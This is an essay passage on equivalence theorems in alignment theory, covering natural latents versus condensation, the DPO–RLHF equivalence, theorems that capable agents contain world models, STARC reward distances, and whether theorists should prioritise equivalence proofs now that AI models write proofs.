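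With more observables, a condensation gives an ordinary natural latent only if smaller groups of observables share almost no information beyond what all of them share. Suppose the bundle for k observables has at most δ bits of entropy once the latents that all k share are known. Those shared latents then have redundancy errors of at most ε and a mediation error of at most ε + kδ. In the example, the bound is useless because c gives no information about a or b, which makes δ 2 bits.

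These theorems show that natural latents are a special case of condensation. They are evidence that either theory has captured what a concept is, but weaker evidence than the agreement of the 1936 definitions was for computability, because Eisenstat knew of natural latents and had much the same aim.

Condensation also gives a second definition of "nearly perfect" that doesn't use scores. It requires that the observables nearly determine the latents, and that latents depend on each other almost entirely through those of larger groups. A later theorem shows that if the score is within ε of its minimum, the errors in both conditions are within ε. The converse bound is looser by a factor that depends on the number of latents. If m latents affect a set of observables, and r of them belong to groups that contain no smaller group with a latent of its own, then errors of η in both conditions guarantee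 only that the score is within (m − 1 + r)η of its minimum. The converse also needs a slightly stronger form of the first condition. For the four bits of data in X₁ and X₃, where m is 3 and r is 2, the factor is only 4, but a model with thousands of concepts could have a factor in the thousands.

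## Equivalences about rewards, policies and agents

Natural latents and condensation are theories about an agent's concepts. Other equivalences in alignment theory concern the rewards that developers train AI systems to pursue and the behaviour that results. An equivalence between reward functions and policies led to a common way to train language models.

### Rewards and policies

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, it is the probability π(y|x) of each response y to a prompt x. Developers first train a model to imitate large amounts of text, then often adjust it using people's judgments about which of two responses is better. The traditional method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, which gives each response a score r(x, y) that should be higher for responses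 people prefer. They then sample responses from the language model, score them, and adjust the model to produce high-scoring responses more often.

The reward model is reliable only on responses similar to the ones people compared. RLHF therefore penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the language model as it was before this training. For each prompt, the aim is to maximize

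E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average is over responses drawn from π, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (here with natural logarithms), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has a simple formula:

1. Both terms are averages over responses drawn from π, so they combine into −β times the average of ln[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))].
2. The weights π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) don't normally add up to 1. Let Z(x) be their sum over all responses, and let π\* be the distribution that results from dividing each weight by Z(x). The objective is then β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*).
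3. Only the KL term depends on π, and it is smallest, at zero, when π = π\*.

The best policy is therefore π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

This formula is hard to use directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, avoided the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x).

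Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons from 1952, people prefer response y₁ to response y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Both rewards contain the term β ln Z(x), which cancels, so the predicted preference depends only on the policy and the reference policy. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) adjusts the policy to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible under this prediction. It doesn't need a separate reward model or any responses sampled during training.

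Suppose β = 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one. The reward gap is 0.1 × (ln 2 − ln ½) = 0.139, so the predicted preference is σ(0.139), or 53.5%. For a prediction of 90%, training would have to increase the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Moderate changes to each word's probability can produce this increase, because a response's probability is a product over its words. If each response has 50 words, raising the probability of each word in the preferred response by 25% and lowering that of each word in the rejected response by 20% is enough.

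The equivalence behind DPO is exact. If two reward functions differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, they predict the same preferences and have the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every family of such reward functions contains one of the form β ln(π/π_ref). It can't contain two, because their policies would differ by a constant factor for each prompt, and that factor must be 1 since each policy's probabilities add up to 1. Each family of rewards therefore corresponds to exactly one policy.

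As with boosting, a proof led to a method that people use. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than RLHF and was at least as good at summarization and single-turn dialogue. Many developers then adopted DPO because it was much simpler to run.

### Why the longer route worked better

Studies kept finding that "online" training, on responses newly sampled from the model, gives better results than "offline" training on a fixed set of comparisons. This was puzzling because RLHF's extra stage should be unnecessary if the two methods are equivalent. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, tried to explain the difference.

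Under ideal conditions, RLHF and DPO provably produce the same policy. The reward models and policies must be able to represent the same reward functions, the optimization must be exact, and the set of available policies must include the best ones. The result holds for any amount of preference data. A reward model also can't contain more information about people's preferences than the data used to fit it.

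Swamy and colleagues then trained language models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize forum posts. They used DPO for both offline and online training, with the same settings and the same human comparisons. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with a reward model, and used the best and worst as a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant when they varied the amount of preference data.

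Further experiments gave evidence against several explanations for the gap between online and offline training. Extra training steps did not account for it, since online training was still better when both used the same number of steps. If redundant samples made optimization easier, more of them should have helped, but nearly tripling the posts used for online training hardly changed the win rate. Online training also improved the offline model when all the comparisons came from a single, narrower source.

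Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that checking a response is often easier than producing one. In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to recognize paths that reach the exit without going through a wall, whereas a policy must choose the right direction from every square. Neural networks tend to need less data to learn simple functions than complicated ones, and a simple reward function can have a complicated best policy. On their account, fitting the reward model first restricts the search to policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. The equivalence theorem assumes that the two sets of functions match, but, like VC dimension, it does not account for which function training is likely to find.

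If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when checking an output is as hard as producing it. For two-word summaries, where there is little to plan, online training raised the win rate by only about one point. It produced no improvement when the reward was the ROUGE-L score, which measures how closely a summary's wording matches one that a person wrote. Checking this score accurately requires the person's summary, and a model that had it could simply copy it. Both results fit the explanation, and either could have contradicted it. But two-word summaries may also leave less room for improvement of any kind, and all the experiments were on summarization, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

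The equivalence also takes much more computation in one direction than the other, as Swamy and colleagues point out. Turning a policy into a reward takes a logarithm, but turning a reward into a policy requires solving a reinforcement learning problem.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) that the equivalence also depends on the reference policy. By the formula for π\*, a reward gap of 0.139 with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the preferred response by four. If the rejected response is ten times as likely as the preferred one under the reference policy, it is still 2.5 times as likely under the best policy. DPO can therefore reduce its training loss while the policy continues to favour responses that people rejected. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective only if the best policy favours the preferred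 response in every pair. They propose adding a constraint to enforce this, and report better results with it on standard benchmarks.

But as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, RLHF's own best policy also favours the rejected response in this example. The cancellation of Z(x) also doesn't depend on which response the policy favours. Their result therefore seems to be more a limit on what both methods guarantee than a limit on the equivalence. A policy that always favours the preferred response would require a different objective, which a proof that DPO matches RLHF can't provide.

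Another weakness of DPO is that its loss depends on the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses only through their ratio. In 2024 Fisch and colleagues showed that training can push the implied reward gap towards infinity, often leaving even the preferred responses with a probability near zero.

### What capable agents must know

A policy can also contain information about its environment. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They proved the much weaker claim that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state. A function that gives the same response to every state would qualify. More recent theorems define a model as something that can predict what the environment will do.

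Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that observes part of its environment and makes one decision. The environment is a causal Bayesian network, a graph showing which variables affect which, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. Someone then intervenes on some of the variables, and the agent knows what the intervention was. For example, a doctor might move to a ward where all the patients have received a particular drug. The agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible.

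If an agent's regret is at most δ after every intervention in a large class, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model from its decisions alone. For small δ, the error in the model's probabilities is at most proportional to δ, though the model may miss weak causal links. Conversely, a causal model with small errors is enough to find decisions whose regret is at most proportional to those errors. Low regret across these interventions is therefore equivalent to having an accurate causal model, up to these bounds.

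The reconstruction uses the probabilities at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose decision A is better than B by an amount a under one intervention, and B is better than A by b under another. If the first intervention happens with probability q and the second one otherwise, an optimal agent should switch from B to A when qa = (1 − q)b. A switch at q = ¼ shows that a is three times b. If one of the interventions fixes every variable, the known utility function gives the advantage under that intervention, and the other advantage can then be calculated from the value of q at the switch. Repeating this for many interventions determines the network.

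The theorem covers "almost all" environments, and Richens and Everitt describe an exception. Suppose X affects how widely Y varies but not its average, and the utility is the sum of Y and the decision. Changing X never affects the expected utility, so no decision can reveal that X influences Y. The theorem also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the environment variables that determine the utility. This excludes most tasks in which an agent takes several steps and each step changes the situation for the next.

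Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result for tasks with several steps. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current one. It can get from any state to any other, and the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′ never changes. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. One can then estimate every P from the agent's policy, with an error of at most

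√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, the agent must take action a in state s ten times, and it can aim to reach s′ either at most r times or more than r times. Its first move has to show which goal it is pursuing. Suppose each attempt leads to s′ with probability P = 0.3. When r = 2, "more than r" is the better choice, with a 61.7% chance of success. When r = 3, "at most r" is better, with a 65.0% chance. An optimal agent therefore switches at r = 3, which it would do only if P were between about 0.26 and 0.36. An agent with δ = ½ could switch one step earlier or later. With more repetitions, the switching point confines P to a narrower range.

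| P | Goal length n | Shortfall δ | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.068 |
| 0.3 | 10,001 | 0.1 | 0.0068 |
| 0.3 | 10,001 | 0.9 | 0.020 |
| 0.001 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.0047 |

An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must still have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. But for an outcome with a probability of 0.001, the bound on the model's error is almost five times that probability. So the theorem does not rule out that a capable agent is badly wrong about rare outcomes, which are often the ones that matter most for safety.

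Richens and colleagues proved that there is no guarantee for agents that only care about the next step, because even an optimal policy for such goals is consistent with any value of P from 0 to 1. The agent's choice can show which action is most likely to lead to a state, but not how likely that is.

They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the models recovered from them. But the average error was low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the longest goal length at which the agent did well on average. This suggests that the theorem's assumption about every goal is stronger than necessary, at least in small environments.

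Pursuing new goals requires less knowledge than adapting to interventions. An agent can plan perfectly if it knows how likely each state is to follow another, but these probabilities usually don't determine whether one variable within a state causes another. An agent that adapts to every intervention covered by the 2024 theorem also has to know these causal relationships.

Even when its assumptions hold, the 2025 theorem doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. An enormous lookup table with a good move for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem, because the information is in the policy as a whole. Researchers also can't learn from the theorem where in a neural network to look for the model.

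In 2026 several papers relaxed the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the environment and to agents that act randomly. For random agents, δ must be below ½, because an agent that chose between two incompatible goals by coin toss, and then pursued its choice perfectly, would achieve at least half the best success rate without revealing anything. Cifuentes also showed that goals offering a choice of only two sequences suffice, and that the error can then shrink in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) starts from a bound on average regret, which is closer to the conditions of the 20-state experiment.

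*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the 2025 theorem as a reason to train language models to predict how an agent's environment will respond. This argument seems weak on its own, because if every sufficiently general agent acquires a world model anyway, developers may not need to train one separately. Whether training one separately saves effort is an empirical question. Richens and colleagues suggest a more direct use, extracting a world model from a capable agent to check whether the agent's plans are safe. Their demonstration falls far short of this, and they leave more scalable methods to future work.

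### Distances between reward functions

A reward function learned from data will rarely be exactly equivalent to the one the developers wanted, so they need a way to measure how far off it is. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) proposed a family of distances for this purpose in *STARC*.

Simply comparing the numbers works badly. Suppose an environment has a single state and three actions, and the intended rewards for the actions are 0, 1 and 2:

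| Learned rewards | Ordinary distance from the intended rewards | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 50 | 57 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 0, −1, −2 | 4.5 | 2 |

The rewards 10, 30 and 50 lead to exactly the same preferences as the intended rewards but are by far the furthest from them in ordinary distance. The rewards 0, 2 and 1 are the closest, although they make the wrong action look best.

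Two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when some combination of three kinds of change turns one into the other. The first is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. The second is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the factor that discounts rewards at each step. Along any path, these additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state. The third moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's expected reward. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 0 and 10 are equivalent to rewards of 5 and 5.

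A STARC distance takes these changes into account in three steps:

1. Replace each reward function with a standard version that is the same for all functions related by potential shaping or by moving reward between an action's results.
2. Divide it by its size, as measured by some norm, unless it is zero.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

In the example, the standard version comes from subtracting the average reward, which turns the intended rewards into −1, 0 and 1, and the rewards 10, 30 and 50 into −20, 0 and 20. Dividing each vector by its length then makes the two identical.

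The guarantees concern regret. Suppose someone switches from policy A to policy B because the learned reward function rates B at least as highly. Let W be the most intended reward that any such switch can lose, as a fraction of the difference in intended reward between the best and worst policies. Suppose three actions have learned rewards of 0, 2 and 1. Tossing a coin between the first two earns an average learned reward of 1, the same as the third action, but an average intended reward of only ½, while the third action earns 2. Switching from the third action to the coin toss therefore loses 1.5 out of a possible 2. No other switch loses more, so W = 0.75.

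A distance d is sound if W is at most some constant U times d, so a small distance guarantees small losses. It is complete if W is at least some positive constant L times d, so a large distance means large losses are possible. Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC distance is both sound and complete, and showed that two earlier distances, EPIC and DARD, lack such guarantees.

They also proved that any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors. If d₁ and d₂ are sound and complete, then L₁d₁ ≤ W ≤ U₂d₂, so d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂, and the same argument holds with d₁ and d₂ swapped. If L is ½ and U is 5 for both, neither distance can be more than ten times the other. This settles how to measure the difference between reward functions only for people who accept W as the right measure of harm. Skalse and colleagues note that W is demanding and that a weaker notion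 of regret might allow other distances.

Constant factors also affect how useful each distance is. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments and measured how well each distance correlated with the regret from choosing the learned function's best policy. A STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856, against 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. Using a different norm raised the STARC figure to 0.873, even though the two versions are equivalent according to the theorem.

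The distances had to be estimated by sampling for a simulated robot arm with continuous positions. A reward function that differed from the intended one only by potential shaping had an estimated distance of 0.90 from it, although the true distance is 0. The estimate for the exact opposite of the intended reward was 1.71. The estimates ranked the test functions in the expected order, but their sizes were not reliable.

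STARC has had much less visible influence than DPO. DPO replaced a training procedure with one that needs less compute. Computing a STARC distance, however, requires the intended reward function, and developers usually learn a reward because they can't write that function down. The distances are therefore mainly useful in test environments where the reward is known, and in proofs about how far a learned reward can be from the intended one.

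## Should alignment theorists put equivalence proofs first?

Wentworth and Lorell expected a single equivalence theorem to support nearly all their later work on natural latents. A more general argument would have alignment theorists put such proofs ahead of their other work. It needs four premises:

1. Equivalence proofs have advanced other fields.
2. The proofs that did so had features that people could have recognized beforehand.
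3. The pairs of definitions in alignment theory have those features.
4. Theorists have no better use for the same effort.

The history of mathematics and computer science gives the first premise some support. The last is the hardest to defend.

### Remembered theorems

Textbooks and surveys preserve the equivalences that turned out to matter, and hardly anyone writes the history of the others. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 equivalence theorems advance their fields, and a few decades later people still discuss 80% of those 50 but only 2% of the other 950. That leaves 40 successes and 19 failures under discussion, an apparent success rate of about two thirds, although the true rate was 5%.

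Some lists of equivalences include entries whether or not they led to progress, such as those for the Riemann hypothesis and the Kadison–Singer problem. Perhaps one entry on each list helped lead to a proof. But both problems are famous, so these lists aren't random samples either.

A fair sample would start with every equivalence theorem announced in the abstracts of a few journals between, say, 1985 and 1995. The theorems have to be that old because some equivalences take decades to pay off, as Gotsman and Linial's did. The study would also need:

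- other theorems from the same journals, for comparison;
- equivalences that people tried and failed to prove, which journals rarely publish;
- a judgment, for each later advance, of whether it depended on the equivalence.

If 5% of ordinary theorems and 10% of equivalences led to an advance, a study would need about 435 theorems of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The well-known cases show that an equivalence can advance a field, but without such a study we don't know how often that happens.

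### What people could have seen beforehand

Five features recur in the successful cases, though few cases have all of them. The definitions arose independently, one side had better tools, the translation was constructive, the translation lost little, and the formalism suited what people wanted to study. However, these features may be obvious only in hindsight.

Independence is the easiest to judge in advance, since anyone can look up who wrote a definition and why. It is much harder to judge whether a translation will bring the right tools to a problem. In 1982 logicians seemed to have the right tools for P versus NP, but their game-based proof methods fail on ordered graphs. When Weaver restated the Kadison–Singer problem in 2004, almost nobody noticed how close it was to questions that computer scientists would soon be able to answer. Someone ranking the two translations at the time could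 easily have made the mistake of putting the logicians' first.

Theorists can partly choose whether to look for a constructive proof, but they usually learn how large the loss is only from the proof itself. Later proofs may reduce it, as happened for private learning, where a doubly exponential bound became nearly linear within six years. Numerical experiments can give an early indication of the loss, but they only cover the cases that someone tries.

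People can often test early whether a formalism suits its subject, if they think of the right test. The random-label experiment of 2017 only required changing the labels in a standard dataset. It exposed a mismatch between VC theory and neural networks that proving more equivalences within the theory would not have revealed.

### Who stands behind the definitions

Most pairs of definitions in alignment theory don't have independent origins, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. The same two people proposed the stochastic and deterministic definitions of a natural latent, and Eisenstat knew of natural latents when proposing condensation. A translation between such definitions also tends to reach only people who already work on the problem. adamShimi (2021) wrote in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* that applied work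 had far more researchers, publications and prestige, while conceptual work depended on "a trickle of new people".

Direct Preference Optimization is the clearest exception. It connected reinforcement learning with a statistical model of preferences, both of which had large literatures.

Natural latents are also closer to an established field than the objection suggests. In 1973 Péter Gács and János Körner measured what two variables have in common by the most information that can be computed from either variable alone. In 1975 Aaron Wyner measured it by the least information that makes them independent once it is known. These measures correspond roughly to redundancy and mediation. For a fair bit and a copy with a 10% error rate, the Gács–Körner measure is 0, the mutual information is 0.531 bits and Wyner's measure is 0.873 bits. All three are equal exactly when the variables have a natural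 latent with no error. An alignment theorist who states a conjecture in these terms is more likely to interest information theorists in it.

### Other uses of the same effort

Looking for an example that separates two definitions often takes much less work than trying to prove them equivalent. Two variables with two values each have four combinations, which can be sorted into groups in only 15 ways. With three values each, there are nine combinations and 21,147 ways to group them. Each grouping corresponds to a deterministic latent, so a computer can try all of them for thousands of small distributions and compare the best one with random latents. A counterexample can save months of work on a false conjecture, and a failed search gives people more reason to attempt a proof.

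New definitions can help in cases where an equivalence proof wouldn't. Many distributions have no natural latent, so proving two definitions of a natural latent equivalent doesn't help with them. Condensation can still describe some of these distributions. But each new definition needs its own theorems and tests, and a small field can't examine many.

Experiments can show whether a formalism describes real systems. If neural networks represent concepts in a form that neither formalism covers, proving the two equivalent is of little use to someone trying to align a network.

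Equivalence proofs as a class therefore don't deserve priority. It makes more sense to look first for an example that separates the two formalisms, then test the formalism on simple trained systems, and attempt a full proof once somebody can name a result it would transfer from one to the other.

### Wentworth, Shimi and Christiano on method

John Wentworth has argued that alignment depends on finding the "true name" of concepts such as agency and human values. A true name is a mathematical definition that still works when someone optimizes hard for it. Correlation fails this test as a measure of shared information. Suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y = X². Their correlation is zero, yet they share 0.918 bits of mutual information. An optimizer that has to remove the correlation between two variables can therefore leave shared information in place. Requiring it to remove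 the mutual information prevents this.

Wentworth thinks an equivalence with a large loss is worth much less than a tight one. Suppose two measures of harm always agree to within a factor of ten. A system that reduces one to 0.01 may leave the other at 0.1. Such cases might be rare in ordinary data, but an optimizer will select them if they are the easiest way to reduce the measure it was given.

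adamShimi is wary of formalism for its own sake, and writes that "what matters is deconfusion, not formalization". Deconfusion means making a subject clear enough to reason about. adamShimi's worry is that a formal model looks so much more like serious research than the intuition behind it that people forget which of them they were trying to clarify.

Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that Pearl's theory of causality was itself a case of deconfusion. He also compared people who are confused about decision theory to people who don't know whether chess is computable and so would struggle to design a good chess program. adamShimi answered that even Pearl's theory may not be the right abstraction, since later work at the institute questioned some of its assumptions.

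By this standard, the short proof that relates natural latents to condensation for two observables is more valuable than its modest conclusion suggests, because readers can see from it why the two agree. The machine-checked proof about stochastic and deterministic latents has so far given an answer without an explanation.

In Paul Christiano's method, a researcher starts with a plausible story in which the best existing alignment technique leads to disaster. The researcher simplifies the story as far as possible, designs an algorithm that handles that case, and repeats the process, then combines the algorithms into one. An equivalence proof matters here only if it helps an algorithm handle the next story, and proving one direction is often enough for that.

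Theorists measure errors in natural latents by averages, which also fits badly with Christiano's focus on the worst case. An average uncertainty of 0.01 bits is compatible with complete certainty 99% of the time and a fair coin toss in the other 1%, and the next story could be about that 1%.

### When proofs are cheap

AI models have greatly reduced the effort theorists need to prove a theorem. Models wrote the proof of the natural latents theorem, and other people then improved its constant, largely by leaving models to work on it. If a proof takes only a few days of a theorist's attention, many more equivalences are worth trying to prove, including some that will probably lead nowhere.

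Checking that the computer has proved the intended statement still takes care. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI that allows zero as one of the numbers in Fermat's Last Theorem. Since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, it could then produce a formally correct proof that the theorem is false. *Prove2Me* (2026) warns that an AI-written statement can also be vacuous or omit a hypothesis.

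Similarly, the first machine-checked extension of natural latents to more than two observables turned out to use a weaker form of redundancy than its author had intended. A later version covers both forms.

In *Lean Atlas*, Yanahama and Sannai (2026) measured how much of this checking a tool can eliminate. Their tool picks out the definitions and statements in a Lean project that a person must read to know what the project proves. It reduced the number of items to read by 94–99% in three projects made up mostly of proofs, but by only 27.3% in one made up mostly of definitions. The natural latents theorem is easy to check because its definitions are short. An equivalence between two theories of agents would probably be harder to check, because it would also have to define their environments, goals and policies.

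### Proofs that nobody has read

The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis started a dispute about whether a proof that nobody understands advances a field. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that it does not. In their account, a proof is special because a mathematician can in principle check it without trusting anyone else. Ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, but other experts can understand them, repair them and use their ideas elsewhere. Many people regard fully formal proofs as the ideal because a machine can check every step. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI-written formal proofs should make mathematicians reconsider this ideal and ask what they want from a proof.

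The Association for Human Mathematics, in *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), objected that nobody could claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it. It also said no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct, but the Lean and Mathlib communities removed that doubt when they certified the proof.

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, takes the opposite view, calling the same result perhaps the most momentous event in the history of modern mathematics. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, suggests a way to reconcile the two views. Mathematicians used to both produce proofs and explain them, and AI is separating these roles. An unread proof is then like an astronomical observation, which can be reliable long before anyone explains it.

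In a precedent from algebra, Niels Henrik Abel proved in 1824 that no formula using roots solves the general fifth-degree equation. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's proof, while Évariste Galois's conceptual framework transformed algebra. Abel's proof still settled the question. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Terence Tao's proposal that mathematicians give less credit for being first and more for explaining a result until it has "its right proof rather than its first proof".

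Whether an unread proof of an equivalence is enough depends on what people want to do with the equivalence. Someone who only wants to carry a theorem from one formalism to another just needs the equivalence to be true, and an unread proof can establish that. But boosting and Direct Preference Optimization came from the proofs themselves, so the theorems would have been much less useful if nobody had read their proofs. Constructive proofs are a partial exception because people can run a procedure without understanding why it works, which is a good reason to ask AI models for constructive proofs where possible.

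### How well models choose

If models can supply the proofs, perhaps they can also choose what to prove. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. They started from 93 proposals by people and had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 new ones in response to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident in both scores, which differed by at least two points.

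Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and the other models were no better than chance, allowing for sampling error. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question it was written for. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question improved the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points.

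Disagreement among researchers is just as relevant to choosing which equivalences to prove. When two proposals answered the same question, researchers' initial preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion and when only confident judgments were counted. If experienced researchers can barely agree on which proposal is better, the features that make a proposal promising can't be very obvious.

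The test includes only proposals for empirical work, and its labels record what researchers preferred, not which projects succeeded. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The schedule supports this objection, since it allowed 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for 15 proposals, or ten minutes each.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals from six models, across four research areas, with what researchers went on to publish. The models chose the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. In blinded reviews, experts rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the largest gap in expected success. So for now, people still have to choose which equivalences to try to prove.

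### Five questions for a candidate

The features of past successes can serve as questions to ask before starting on a proof:

1. Did different people write the two definitions, for different purposes?
2. Which tool on one side could solve a problem stated on the other?
3. Would the proof give a procedure that someone could run?
4. How much loss would make the result useless?
5. What observation would show that the formalism doesn't fit its subject?

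Theorists could try to prove a fuller equivalence between condensation and natural latents. Gillen and Daniel C's result for two observables doesn't extend directly to more, as the earlier example with four observables shows. A better conjecture might compare a condensation with a whole family of natural latents, one for each pair of observables. One direction holds, because for any two observables, bundling all the latents whose groups contain both gives a natural latent for the pair, with errors no larger than the condensation's.

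Three bits are enough to refute the converse. Let X₁ and X₂ be fair coin tosses, and let X₃ be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Any two of these bits are independent, so for every pair, a constant is a natural latent with no error. But the three bits have no perfect condensation. In a perfect condensation, each observable determines every latent whose group contains it, so a latent shared by two independent bits must be constant. Each bit then needs its own latent, so the score for all three is at least 3 bits, while their joint entropy is 2 bits.

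A correct equivalence would therefore also need conditions on larger groups, and the loss would have to stay small as the number of observables grows. The candidate would do fairly well on the third question, since the known translations only bundle or relabel latents. It does worst on the first two, because the definitions have closely related origins and both sides already use the same tools from information theory. It also leaves the fifth question open, and theorists would probably learn more from testing either theory on the concepts in a trained network.

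The other candidate is a converse to the 2025 theorem that an agent which does well at every goal up to a certain length must contain an accurate model of its environment. The converse would be that an accurate model is enough to do well. Richens and Everitt already proved such a result for single decisions. For longer tasks, the errors that the 2025 theorem allows are too large to guarantee this. Suppose the only way into some state is an action that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. An agent that keeps repeating the action will eventually reach the state. But the theorem's error bound can exceed such a small probability, so the recovered model may estimate it as zero. A planner that relies on this model finds no route to the state and never attempts the action. With a shortfall of 0.1, the bound rules out an estimate of zero only for goals with more than about 2,200 subgoals.

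A converse can be proved if goals have deadlines. Suppose every goal has a limit of T steps, and each of the model's next-state predictions is within total variation distance η of the truth. Any plan's success rate then differs by at most Tη between the model and reality, so the plan that looks best in the model has a real success rate at most 2Tη below that of the best plan. For T = 100 and η = 0.001, this difference is at most 0.2.

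This candidate does better on the first two questions. Reinforcement learning researchers studied both planning and model accuracy long before these theorems, and they have well-developed tools for relating the two. The candidate is weakest on the third question, because without a limit on computing time, most of the converse would repeat standard planning theory. A version with such a limit would be more useful for safety. The rules of chess are a perfect model of the game, but computing perfect play from them is far beyond any computer, so an evaluator who extracts an accurate model from an AI system also needs to know how much more computation would turn it into a capable agent.
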